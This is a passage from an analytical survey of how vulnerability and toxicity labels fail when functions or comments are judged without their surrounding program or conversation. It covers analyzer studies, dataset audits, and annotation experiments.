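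Missing context is only one reason analyzers miss flaws. Chen and colleagues ran CodeQL on 1,200 complete, compilable vulnerable programs, and it missed 83.5% of them. It missed 93.4% of the 1,171 isolated vulnerable functions from MegaVul. Because the two sets contain different code, the whole gap can't be attributed to missing context. Most of the misses would probably remain if every function came with its program.

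### Labels from function bodies alone

Researchers also use analyzers' verdicts as labels for datasets. For *LLMVul*, Farhad and Dass (2026) collected C and C++ functions that programmers had written with the help of AI. They searched 1,200 popular GitHub repositories for commits that credited a tool such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot. From each commit they took only the added or modified lines and used a parser to find functions in them. They kept functions of 5 to 150 lines and removed duplicates, which left 21,430 functions from 226 repositories. If a commit changed only part of a function, this method could lose some of the function's own code as well as the code around it.

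Three tools then examined each function body on its own. Semgrep applied rules about dangerous calls and about commands built from input. Flawfinder, a simpler scanner, looked for calls to functions on its built-in list of risky ones. The third tool was a set of 54 text patterns that Farhad and Dass based on existing catalogues of dangerous functions. The label depended on a vote:

| Tools that flagged the function | Label | Functions |
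|---|---|---|
| Two or three | Vulnerable | 1,540 (7.2%) |
| One | Uncertain | 2,679 (12.5%) |
| None | Safe | 17,211 (80.3%) |

Farhad and Dass keep the uncertain functions in the dataset but leave them out of the part intended for training classifiers.

Voting among tools corrects errors best when the tools make different mistakes. These three all match the text of a function against known risky patterns, and none has access to the code that calls it. If the caller has already checked the input, all three may raise the same false alarm. Two votes are therefore good evidence that the function contains a risky call, but much weaker evidence that anyone could exploit it. For 411 of the 1,540 functions, the assigned weakness type is the use of a dangerous function. In Black and colleagues' terms, the "vulnerable" label describes a weakness.

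The "safe" label is harder to justify because it means only that no tool found a known pattern. The tools also find no known pattern when a function doesn't check the user's permissions or uses a null pointer from another function. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to classify such functions as safe.

To test the labels, Farhad and Dass independently judged 100 of the functions labelled vulnerable and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. They saw only each function's body and assigned weakness type, so neither could see whether a caller performed a check. The high kappa therefore shows agreement about the excerpts, not about the program each came from. It also doesn't show how many labels were correct, since two raters who both rejected half of them could reach the same kappa. The tools had already flagged all 100 functions, so the test provides no information about flaws in the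 17,211 functions labelled safe.

Farhad and Dass write that they left out CodeQL because its C and C++ analysis needs code that compiles. But GitHub documents a mode without this requirement, and Chen and colleagues used it on isolated functions, so the exclusion wasn't strictly necessary. CodeQL would probably have added little on function bodies alone. However, LLMVul records the repository, the change and the line numbers for every function, so researchers could retrieve the complete program, run an analyzer on it and keep the alerts that fall within the function. Farhad and Dass plan to build the infrastructure for this. Most datasets of human-written code take their labels from security patches instead. These labels don't depend on what an analyzer can detect, but they have other problems.

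### Alerts that conflict with the task

An analyzer can have all the code and still lack context, because the program's purpose and where it will run aren't in the code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving language models analyzers' alerts while the models are writing Python programs. In their Steering method, Semgrep checks the unfinished program after each new line if the code so far parses. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the code from the flagged line onwards, adds the alert and a recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

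The researchers first checked how well alerts identify insecure programs. On a benchmark called RiskyPy, an LLM judge decided whether each working program had a flaw that someone could exploit in the context of its task. It judged 48 to 61% of the flagged programs insecure, depending on which model had written them, compared with 46 to 58% of all working programs. The alerts were therefore nearly uninformative about whether a program was insecure.

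Both results need some caution. RiskyPy's designers chose tasks whose solutions tend to set off analyzers, and the tools flagged at least three quarters of the working programs. Alerts that common can't do much to distinguish vulnerable programs from safe ones. The judge's standard is also uncertain. Two experts who labelled 50 programs agreed with each other on only 33 of them, and the judge agreed with each expert on slightly more. The true share of false alarms could therefore be well above or below the reported range.

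On another benchmark, SecEvalPlus, the analyzers raised few alerts and flagged at most 5.6% of the working programs that failed a security test. The analyzers had no rules for most of the flaws. The programs were complete solutions to small tasks, so missing context did not cause the low detection rate.

The clearest case of missing context comes from BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications. A server set to listen on the address 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from any network, and a Semgrep rule flags this setting because it can expose the server to strangers. But each BaxBench application runs in a container, an isolated environment on the test machine, and the tests connect from outside it, so the task requires 0.0.0.0. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. In 83 cases, an alert from this rule interrupted a model and the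 program written without alerts had worked. The model removed the required setting in 79 of them.

Removing the setting typically made the application unreachable. With Steering, the share of applications from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models tested, that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that the benchmark's attacks broke into also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but this is poor evidence of better security, because an attack can't reach a server that accepts no outside connections.

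The rule describes a real weakness, and the analyzer identified it correctly. But the reason the setting was acceptable was in the task description, so more code would not have prevented the mistake. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing such alerts before a model receives them. They also suggest letting the model contest an alert by explaining why the task requires the flagged behavior.

Giving a model alerts as feedback also makes their absence weaker evidence that its code is secure. Lunghi and colleagues tried four methods of passing alerts to three models on RiskyPy. The share of programs that worked and set off no alert rose significantly in all 12 combinations, but the share that worked and that the judge considered secure rose significantly in only two. Measuring the benefit with the same analyzers would have greatly overstated it.

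### Analyzers built for incomplete programs

Programmers wanted to analyze incomplete code long before language models existed, and early solutions mostly guessed the missing parts. *Execution of Partial State Machine Models* (2021) surveys fuzzy parsers, which extract the broad structure of code that is incomplete or contains errors, and heuristics that guess the types in unfinished Java programs. *JCoffee* (2020) presents a tool that tries to compile a Java fragment, reads the compiler's error messages, adds declarations for whatever is missing and tries again. The resulting program compiles but may differ from the one the fragment came from. If the compiler reports an unknown function, the tool can infer what type of value the function should return, but not whether the original function cleaned its input.

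Joern, an analysis tool popular with vulnerability researchers, also uses a fuzzy parser. According to its documentation, it can import code that has missing parts or no working build. This solves the problem of parsing a fragment but not the later problems of analyzing it. For example, Joern can represent find_orders without having any information about its callers.

Compilers can't rely on guesses, because a wrong guess could make them produce a faulty program. *PIP* (Krogstie, Själander and colleagues, 2025) presents an analysis that works out which memory each pointer in a C file might point to when the rest of the program is unavailable. Instead of guessing what the missing code does, the analysis assumes that it may do anything the language permits with any memory it can reach.

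Suppose a file contains two private variables, x and y, and a public pointer that holds the address of x. The file also calls a function defined elsewhere, which returns another pointer. That pointer might point to x, because outside code can read x's address from the public pointer, but it can't point to y, because the file never exposes y's address. The conclusion about y holds for every complete program that could include the file, so it meets the condition that the previous section set for labels.

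The analysis also helps compilers determine whether two pointers might lead to the same memory. On 3,659 C files, it gave 40% fewer "maybe" answers than a basic analysis from the compiler toolkit LLVM. But it requires a file that compiles, so it can handle missing callers and called functions but not a missing type definition.

Worst-case assumptions are less attractive for finding security flaws, because an analyzer that assumed the worst about every caller would flag find_orders in both programs, along with many harmless functions. If it raised no alert, however, that would be evidence of safety, at least for the kinds of flaw it covers. Semgrep instead makes what it calls "reasonable" assumptions and tells users to expect both false alarms and missed flaws. Those errors are tolerable when a person treats each alert as a suggestion to look at the code, but they make the results a weaker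 basis for dataset labels that nobody will check.

SymLift, the tool that Chen and colleagues built, uses a language model to make up for the failed compilation. The model translates a function into a simplified form of the low-level code that a compiler would produce. A conventional program then extracts facts from the translation and applies fixed rules to them. One of their examples is a function that reads an entry from a list after checking that the requested position is below the number of entries. It doesn't check for negative positions, so a caller that passes −1 could make it read memory before the start of the list. SymLift reports the missing check and lists the facts behind the report. Chen and colleagues say that the report doesn't establish whether any caller passes a negative number.

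SymLift's scores barely changed when the researchers cut the Juliet programs down to functions. Its F1 was 92.9% on the complete programs and 93.4% on the fragments. This is good evidence that SymLift can work without compilation, but weaker evidence that it can work without context, because Juliet consists of small test programs written around known flaws, many of which are probably visible in the function itself.

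On MegaVul, SymLift found 1,006 of the 1,171 vulnerable functions and raised very few false alarms. The low number of false alarms may be largely due to failed analyses. SymLift completed its analysis for 76.4% of the 1,371 functions, which leaves 324 failures, and Chen and colleagues count a failure as "no alert". SymLift missed only 165 vulnerable functions, so if the completion and detection figures come from the same run, at least 159 of the failures must be among the 200 functions without a known vulnerability. Most of those 200 functions would then have counted as correct only because SymLift never finished analyzing them. Chen and colleagues warn that a failed analysis doesn't show that code is safe.

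*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an analyzer on programs that still have gaps in them. A diffusion language model starts with a program of only blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. Several times during this process, the analyzer puts a made-up name in each remaining blank so that the code parses, then searches for paths from untrusted input to a sink. Where no such path is visible yet, it also applies pattern rules, for example to find a dangerous call that lacks the necessary check. The system then blanks out the suspicious part, or adds new blanks for a missing check, and the model fills them in again.

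False alarms are likely because the model may not have written the missing check yet. Shao and colleagues argue that these mainly add some computation, and their results largely support this. On one benchmark, the corrections broke at most 3.1% of the programs that had worked without them. On another, LLMSecEval+, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 14.7% to 24.7%. The share reached only 17.3% when the researchers replaced their own tool with Semgrep or Bandit, a Python analyzer, and CodeQL was too slow to finish.

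The BaxBench models did far more damage by acting on a false alarm, because in their case the alert contradicted the task and the correct response was to change nothing. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on what happens after it is raised. A model that rewrites a few words can often recover, but a wrong label stays in a dataset until someone checks it against the program.

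## Vulnerability datasets that label functions taken out of their programs

Researchers who train vulnerability detectors need thousands of functions labelled vulnerable or safe. The most popular datasets take these labels from past security fixes. A fix is good evidence that the old program had a flaw, but weaker evidence that any particular function in it caused the flaw.

### How a repair becomes a label

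Programmers save their work in sets of changes called commits. When a commit repairs a vulnerability, dataset makers usually label the old version of every function it changed "vulnerable". They label the repaired versions and the functions that didn't change "safe", as Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*.

The datasets differ mainly in how their makers find the commits. *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents BigVul, which was built by following links from CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to code changes on GitHub. *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) contains 18,945 vulnerable functions from 7,514 commits, found through two websites where developers track security problems.

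*Devign* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2019) involved more human judgement. The team searched for commits whose messages contained words such as "injection", and four security researchers then spent about 600 hours working out which of these commits fixed vulnerabilities. But the researchers labelled commits, and each changed function received its commit's label. Devign's safe functions come from commits that the team judged not to fix any vulnerability.

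Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul from the commits in earlier datasets, including BigVul and DiverseVul, but used stricter rules to label functions. A function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one the commit changed. It also counts if the description in the US National Vulnerability Database names it, or names a file in which it was the only function changed. These rules left 6,968 vulnerable functions.

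A label that comes from a repair can have two problems. The function may have inherited the label wrongly, because it had nothing to do with the flaw. Or the function did make its program vulnerable, but nobody can tell this from the function alone, so the label is context-dependent. Dataset makers can correct wrongly inherited labels by examining each repair more closely, but further checking cannot make a context-dependent label decidable from the function alone.

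### Wrongly inherited labels

A function can be mislabeled as vulnerable because it was changed in the same commit as a flawed one. One commit to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. According to *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), three of the changes only added debugging messages. The flaw was in the fourth function, ZSTD_buildCTable, which could write a byte past the end of its output buffer.

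Risse and colleagues measured how common this is. They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, and two researchers independently studied the repair behind each one, along with the vulnerability report if there was one. This took more than 150 hours. The researchers agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion. They concluded that 39 of the BigVul functions, 47 of the Devign functions and 65 of the DiverseVul functions had really been the source of a vulnerability. They couldn't decide about three, and the other 146 had the wrong label for these reasons:

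| Reason for the wrong label | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit wasn't a security repair | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| The function changed only to fit in with the repair | 29 | 19 | 23 |
| The change had nothing to do with the repair | 19 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 61 | 50 | 35 |

The middle row is the largest overall. Suppose programmers fix a function by adding an argument that gives the size of a buffer. They then have to change every function that calls it, and the dataset labels all of those callers vulnerable too. Devign's main problem is instead commits that didn't fix a vulnerability, which account for more than half of its errors despite the 600 hours of manual work.

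Earlier audits had found many wrong labels. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable in each of four datasets. They traced nearly half of BigVul's errors to wrongly identified repairs, particularly in the Chromium browser project. They found that only 29% of the labels they checked in D2A, which come from static analyzer warnings that disappear after a commit, were correct.

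The audits give very different estimates of how many "vulnerable" labels are correct:

| Audit | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues, 70 functions per dataset | 54% | 80% | | |
| Chen and colleagues, 50 functions from DiverseVul and 50 from three older datasets | 25% | | 60% | |
| Ding and colleagues, 50 functions per dataset or labelling rule | | 24% | | 86% and 92% |
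| Risse and colleagues, 100 functions per dataset | 39% | 47% | 65% | |

Small samples explain some of this. With 100 functions, an estimate can easily be off by ten percentage points, and the 25% for BigVul comes from fewer than 50. But sampling error can't explain a range of 24% to 80% for Devign. The auditors also used different criteria. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported problem, and they accepted doubtful cases. Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that was the source of the vulnerability, so a function that merely called the vulnerable one didn't count.

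Ding and colleagues were even stricter in one respect. They counted a label as wrong if the vulnerability was spread across several functions and no single function was vulnerable on its own. This criterion combines the two problems, because a function may have contributed to a real flaw and still be impossible to judge alone.

PrimeVul's figures are far better than the rest, which suggests that stricter rules can remove most wrongly inherited labels. But the rules don't add any code to the function, so they don't address context dependence.

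### Correct labels that the function alone can't support

Risse and colleagues then examined whether anyone could identify the flaw in each of the 151 functions that were actually vulnerable from that function's code alone. They concluded that all 151 required information from outside the function.

Their example from TensorFlow Lite is a good illustration because the function appears to check its input. In simplified form, the important lines are:

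```c
ENSURE(input_size % num_splits == 0, "Not an even split");
slice_size = input_size / num_splits;
```

The function divides an input into equal slices. It uses the % sign, which gives the remainder of a division, to check that the input's size is divisible by num_splits. If the size is 12 and num_splits is 3, the remainder is 0 and each slice has size 4. If num_splits is 5, the remainder is 2, so the function stops with an error message. But Risse and colleagues point out that if num_splits is 0, the check divides by zero and crashes the program.

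This flaw is listed in the CVE catalogue, so DiverseVul's label is correct for TensorFlow Lite, but not for every program that might contain the function.

Adding up the results for the three datasets gives the following kinds of dependence:

| What the verdict depends on | Functions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another function that the code calls | 73 | A buffer overflow is possible only if cfg80211_find_vendor_ie can return certain values |
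| The arguments that callers pass | 64 | A function crashes if the argument sprinc is a null pointer |
| Global variables and macros | 9 | The macro HAVE_VLA decides whether the program includes a buffer of fixed size |
| Type definitions | 3 | A calculation overflows only if one item of the type PP_Flash_MenuItem is large enough |
| The machine the program runs on | 2 | A flaw might require a certain file to be in a directory |

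The two largest groups differ in that a careful caller can prevent a crash that depends on an argument, but often can't prevent one that depends on what a called function returns. Some of the 73 functions in the first row may therefore contain what Le and colleagues call manifest bugs.

Sampling chance is unlikely to explain why all 151 labels are context-dependent. If 2% of such functions could be judged without context, a random sample of 151 would include at least one about 95% of the time. The result depends much more on how the researchers defined their terms.

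One of their rules made context dependence more likely. When programmers could have fixed a flaw either in a function or in its caller, the researchers counted only the called function as vulnerable. A different caller might have prevented such a flaw, so these functions' vulnerability depends on their callers almost by definition. This may partly explain why the share is higher than the 72% in *Graph Is the Verifier*.

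The two researchers agreed on 98% of their judgements about context, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.96. That kappa appears to be a mistake. The formula gives 0.96 if chance agreement is 50%, since (0.98 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.96. But when two people give nearly every item the same label, chance agreement is close to 100% and kappa is close to zero. The 98% agreement still suggests that the researchers applied the same standard, though it can't show that the standard was correct.

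The functions came from 80 projects written mostly in C, where programmers manage memory themselves. Common flaws in the sample included reading or writing outside a buffer and using memory after the program had released it. Whether such a flaw can occur often depends on sizes and pointers that come from outside the function. A password written directly into the code would be easier to recognize in isolation, so I expect flaws of that kind to depend on context less often. The same may be true of flaws in some other languages.

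Risse and colleagues also tested functions labelled secure. They drew 30 from each dataset and tried to invent a reasonable context in which each function would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. For HTTP_Clone, a function from the web cache Varnish, they wrote a small program in which it uses a null pointer.

This number is the least certain in the study because the researchers decided for themselves what was reasonable. A stricter standard that excluded callers no competent programmer would write would give a lower number. The result does show that "safe" is usually a claim about the program as well as the function, but not how often real programs provide a harmful context. A function's code can give evidence about that even when it isn't enough to determine the label.

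### The repair and the failure can be in different functions

Programmers often repair one function to stop another from failing. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the video library FFmpeg. The function dwt_decode53 can read an array outside its bounds. The repair added a check to its caller, ff_dwt_decode, and left dwt_decode53 unchanged.

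The usual method labels ff_dwt_decode "vulnerable" and dwt_decode53 "safe". Risse and colleagues would reverse the labels if a check inside dwt_decode53 would also have worked. Either choice fits the facts, because the flaw consists of one function reading the array without checking and another letting a bad value through. Whether a function has wrongly inherited its label can therefore depend on a convention about which of two functions to blame.

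Li and colleagues built VulTrigger, a tool that starts from a repair and searches for the statement where the flaw takes effect. It found a correct statement for 70% of 769 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, and experienced researchers checked all the results by hand. In 24.3% of the vulnerabilities, the repair and the failure were in different functions, usually with the repair in a function that directly or indirectly called the one that failed. The path from the repair to the failure involved 2.8 functions on average, so adding the immediate caller would sometimes still leave out the relevant code.

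The 24.3% also depends on how Li and colleagues define the point of failure. A memory leak has no obvious one, so they place it at the end of the repaired function, which means leaks could never count as cases where the two functions differ.

Li and colleagues trained five detectors on labels from repairs, which mark only the repaired functions as vulnerable. The detectors' average F1 was 18.7 percentage points lower at finding the functions that fail than at finding the functions that programmers repaired. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the training labels.

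Their figures suggest a simpler explanation for the gap in F1. They set each detector to catch 80% of the vulnerable functions, and it then also flagged between 76% and 82% of the safe ones on both tasks. A detector that flags about 80% of everything is close to guessing, so its precision is roughly the share of vulnerable functions in the test. That share was nearly half in one test and about a quarter in the other, which is enough to produce the gap.

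### Running both versions of the program

Manual audits are slow, so they cover only small samples. Zhang and Chen instead used an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, to audit all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The agent spent about 20 minutes on each label, and the whole audit cost around $60,000.

For each function, the agent retrieved the versions of the program from just before and just after the repair. It read the repair to work out what the flaw might be, then wrote inputs meant to trigger the flaw in the old version. When an input worked, the agent ran it on the repaired version and compared the results. It often used sanitizers, tools that monitor a running program and report errors such as writing outside a buffer, even if the program doesn't crash.

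In the zstd example, the agent's first attempt triggered the sanitizer only because the agent's own test code made the bad write. The agent later found an input that left ZSTD_buildCTable with no space for its output. The old version wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the repaired version returned an error. The agent confirmed the label on this function and corrected the labels on the other three.

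The confirmed label still depends on context. ZSTD_buildCTable writes a byte before checking for space, which is harmful only if the rest of the library can call the function when no space is left. The agent established that it can by running the library.

Zhang and Chen set a different standard for each outcome. To confirm a label, the agent needed an input that triggered a real defect and evidence that the labelled function was responsible. To correct a label, it had to show that the disputed code had run under a suitable attack and explain from the source code why the function wasn't at fault. Failing to trigger a flaw wasn't enough. If the agent had run an attack but the evidence met neither standard, the label remained undecided.

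| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Corrected to "safe" | 43.4% | 1.5% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Attacked but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Not successfully tested | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The undecided labels leave a wide range of possible accuracy. If all the agent's decisions are right, between 40% and 57% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are correct, as are between 56% and 89% of DiverseVul's. PrimeVul's accuracy is high whether or not its undecided labels are correct, which supports the earlier finding of Ding and colleagues.

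Zhang and Chen had two of the paper's authors review 581 decisions without knowing what the agent had decided. The reviewers supported 90 to 92% of the confirmations and 93 to 99% of the corrections, depending on the dataset. They had helped write the criteria, so the review is better evidence that the agent followed the criteria than that the criteria are right.

The audit also found that BigVul had stored some functions incompletely. One entry contains 23 lines of a 129-line function. The invalid memory access is in the missing part, and the stored part runs without any error, so the label is correct for the whole function but wrong for the excerpt.

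### Why the audit and the manual study disagree

On BigVul, the agent's confirmation rate of 40.5% is almost the same as the 39 in 100 that Risse and colleagues found. The match is partly a coincidence, because the agent confirmed 48 of the 100 functions they examined.

The agent reached a decision on 92 of the 100 functions and agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of them, for a kappa of 0.55. The two human studies also have a kappa of 0.55 on the 70 functions they share. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent confirmed a function as vulnerable that Risse and colleagues considered secure. In seven of these cases, they had attributed the vulnerability to another function in the same commit, and in the other ten, they had judged that the commit wasn't a security fix.

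Both sides may be right in many of these cases because they used different criteria. Risse and colleagues looked for the source of the vulnerability that the commit repaired. Zhang and Chen confirmed a label if the function caused any real defect, even one that differed from the reported defect and remained after the repair. They also didn't require proof that an attacker could reach the defect. When their agent couldn't build the whole program, it ran the function inside test code that was supposed to preserve the important conditions, so the agent supplied part of the context. A confirmed function therefore has a demonstrated defect, which is more than what Black and colleagues call a weakness but less than a proven vulnerability.

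On DiverseVul, the agent confirmed 56% of the labels, compared with 65% in the manual check. Its rate is lower mainly because it left a third of the labels undecided. The two studies agree on 68 of the 87 functions decided in both.

In the manual study, the agent reached a decision on 87 of the 100 DiverseVul functions, compared with 66% of the whole dataset, and corrected 28 of the 100, compared with 11% overall. Random sampling would almost never produce differences this large. Zhang and Chen took the agent's decisions for the manual study from a separate record of its runs, which may have used a different standard, so the agreement found on DiverseVul may not hold for the published labels.

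### Identical functions with opposite labels

Zhang and Chen also compared the text of the functions after removing comments and differences in spacing. Of 25,807 distinct function bodies labelled vulnerable, 2,707 (about one in ten) also appear with the label "safe". For 2,210 of these, the conflicting labels come from different datasets.

Conflicts within a dataset are rarer partly because dataset makers remove duplicates. When Chen and colleagues built DiverseVul, they added the vulnerable functions first and then skipped any exact copy of a function already present. If a function was vulnerable in one program and safe in another, only the "vulnerable" label survived. This makes the dataset look more consistent but hides evidence that the label depends on the program.

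Some conflicting labels are simply errors. Croft and colleagues found that BigVul labels a function safe if a repair elsewhere in the same file does not change it. If someone later discovers that the function was flawed all along, a second copy enters the dataset labeled vulnerable. In Devign, the same repair sometimes appeared in two parallel versions of a project, and the team recognized it in only one.

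In other conflicts, both labels are right. Croft and colleagues checked 70 "vulnerable" labels in Juliet, the collection of small test programs, and found no errors. Yet a quarter of Juliet's functions have an exact copy with the opposite label. Many of its programs use helper functions that, for instance, write to a buffer without checking its size. The same helper appears in a vulnerable program that passes it a dangerous value and in a safe program that doesn't. These pairs violate the exact condition for an excerpt to carry its source's label, and better labelling can't remove the conflict.

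When copies of a function have conflicting labels, Zhang and Chen keep the label that their tests support and remove the other copies. If the tests are inconclusive, they leave the function out. This works well when the conflict comes from a labeling error. But if a function is dangerous in one program and harmless in another, the corrected dataset will contain a single label that is true in only one of those programs.

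### What detectors learn from these labels

The best published detector reached an F1 of 96% on BigVul, which is surprisingly high if the labels can't be determined from the functions alone. Risse and colleagues tested how much of such a score could come from word counts alone, using a simple classifier that took 30 minutes to train and test on a laptop.

Their results are easier to interpret when compared with those of a detector that calls every function vulnerable. That detector has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of functions that are vulnerable, so its F1 depends only on that share.

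| Dataset | Share labelled vulnerable | F1 if every function is called vulnerable | F1 from word counts | F1 of the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 9% | 86% | 96% |
| Devign | 47.9% | 65% | 62% | 68% |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 10% | 11% | 48% |

The word counts show a large shortcut in BigVul. The evidence for one is much weaker in Devign, where the word-count classifier has a lower F1 than a detector that ignores the code. The classifier's accuracy of 63% is more informative, since calling every function safe would give 52%. On DiverseVul, word counts are hardly better than calling every function vulnerable, so they can't explain the best detector's score. That detector may rely on subtler clues, or on real but incomplete evidence of flaws.

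Chen and colleagues found some support for the first explanation when they combined DiverseVul with older datasets. A detector that scored 49% on projects it had trained on scored 9.4% on new projects. Clues that help in one project but not in another probably reflect the habits of that project's programmers rather than flaws in the code.

Wrongly inherited labels inflate scores in another way. Zhang and Chen used corrected labels to test five detectors that had been trained on the original ones. F1 fell for every detector, by 4 to 27 percentage points on BigVul and 5 to 9 on DiverseVul. CodeT5, a language model for code, fell the most, from 88% to 61% on BigVul.

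Another detector, LineVul, had almost the same recall on BigVul after the audit corrected the labels, but its precision fell from 91% to 47%. The published figures imply that for every 100 truly vulnerable functions it caught, it also flagged about 82 whose labels the audit had corrected to "safe". Under the original labels, these had counted as correct detections. LineVul seems to have learned to recognize functions that programmers change during a repair, whether or not they contain the flaw.

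Retraining on the corrected labels improved F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset. On BigVul, much of this benefit depended on how Zhang and Chen handled the corrected functions in the test. When they left these functions out, four of the five detectors did better with the original training labels. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

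StarCoder2, a code model that is small by today's standards, had an F1 of 68% on BigVul but 3% on PrimeVul, a stricter benchmark. Training on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score to 18%. The drop between benchmarks can't be attributed entirely to better labels, because Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates and tested the model only on code newer than its training examples.

The PrimeVul paper also tested detectors on pairs of nearly identical functions, one from before a repair and one from after it. Even after training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 labelled both functions correctly in only 2% of the pairs and called both safe in 88%. Word counts and project habits are of little help because they are almost the same in both versions. But each function still came without its program, so the test can't show whether a detector overlooked the flaw or lacked the code needed to recognize it.

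## Toxicity labels for comments read without their conversation

Missing context is easier to study in online comments than in code. For a few cents per judgement, researchers can show people the same comment with and without the rest of the conversation and count how often the label changes. Several teams have done this since 2020, and all found that context changes some labels, but they disagree about whether it mostly adds or removes toxic labels.

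### How comments lose their threads

The annotators of most toxicity datasets saw comments without their threads. Civil Comments, a large archive of comments from news sites, is typical. Its raters judged each comment alone, on a scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, count a comment in this archive as toxic if at least half of its raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic".

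Toxic comments are rare, so many researchers search for them with lists of hateful words. These searches find comments that look toxic on their own, but miss sarcastic replies like "Great argument!" from Wikipedia. A random sample would include some of those replies, but raters who see them without the conversation will probably mark them harmless.

### What the previous comment can change

A comment can look harmless on its own but be abusive in its thread because it agrees with an abusive post. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) gives the example "A brick is more effective," a Reddit reply to someone who wanted to hit a woman in the face with a chair. Annotators who saw only the reply labeled it neutral, while those who saw both comments labeled it hate speech.

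Conversely, counter-speech, which opposes someone else's hate, can look hateful when read alone. Some of it repeats the hateful words, as in the earlier examples of use and mention, but some is just rude. "You're a sick person" looks like an insult until one reads the crude sexual taunt it answers. Of the comments that Yu and colleagues' annotators recognized as counter-speech when they saw the previous comment, 55% looked neutral alone and 19% looked like hate speech. A site that deleted hate speech without reading the threads would delete about a fifth of the counter-speech in this sample.

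Without its thread, a sarcastic comment can seem more or less toxic than it is. A sarcastic "Great argument!" looks like praise when read alone. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) describes a tweet that seems to sneer at the victims of a crime, but in its thread mocks a university trustee who had said he wasn't "totally out" of sympathy for the victims.

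Friends swear at each other without meaning any harm, and members of a group may reclaim a slur that others use against them. The thread helps only if it shows how the speakers are related, which it often doesn't. It did help in Menini and colleagues' data, where the association between swear words and the label "abusive" was 0.77 when annotators saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they saw the thread. On this scale, 0 means no association and 1 means the two always go together.

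### Four experiments

Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment. The other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. Three people in each group judged each comment. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine of these were labeled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

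Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, used a much larger sample of 10,000 comments from Civil Comments. Five new annotators judged each comment with its parent comment, which the original raters hadn't seen. The researchers defined a comment's context sensitivity as the difference between the shares of the two groups who found it toxic. If 70% of raters find a comment toxic alone and none do with the parent, its sensitivity is 70 percentage points.

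The share stayed the same for 66.1% of the comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. Some of these changes must be ordinary disagreement, because two groups of raters rarely split in exactly the same proportion even when they see the same thing. In another random sample of 250 comments, Xenos and colleagues counted only differences too large to be easily explained by chance, and found that 17.2% of the comments were context-sensitive. When they reduced the scores for the 10,000 comments to "toxic" or "non-toxic", only 5.3% of the labels changed. The estimate of how many comments depend on context can therefore be 34%, 17% or 5%, depending on what counts as a change.

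Menini and colleagues studied 8,018 tweets from an existing dataset. Crowd workers first judged each tweet with the earlier tweets in its thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the tweets alone. Workers labeled 800 of the tweets (10%) abusive when they saw the thread and 1,472 (18%) when they didn't.

Yu and colleagues searched Reddit for comments containing hateful words and paired each one with its parent and with its replies, which gave them 6,846 pairs. One group of annotators saw both comments in a pair and another saw only the second, which they labelled as hate speech, counter-speech or neutral. The label changed for 38.3% of the comments, which the abstract overstates as "most comments". Of the comments labelled hateful when shown with the parent, 34% were labelled neutral without it. The paper's text describes this change backwards, as if many hateful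 comments became neutral once annotators saw the parent.

The next table compares the four studies on the same measures. "Toxic" includes what Menini and colleagues call abusive and what Yu and colleagues call hate speech. I calculated the last two columns from the published figures. For Xenos and colleagues' comments, the two totals come from Yue and Vance, and I could calculate only limits for the last two columns from them.

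| Study | Toxic alone | Toxic with context | Of those toxic alone, share that lost the label | Of the rest, share that gained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues (Wikipedia) | 4.4% | 6.4% | 36% | 4% |
| Xenos and colleagues (news sites) | 7.2% | 1.2% | At least 83% | At most 1.3% |
| Menini and colleagues (Twitter) | 18% | 10% | 59% | 3% |
| Yu and colleagues (Reddit) | 25% | 28% | 36% | 16% |

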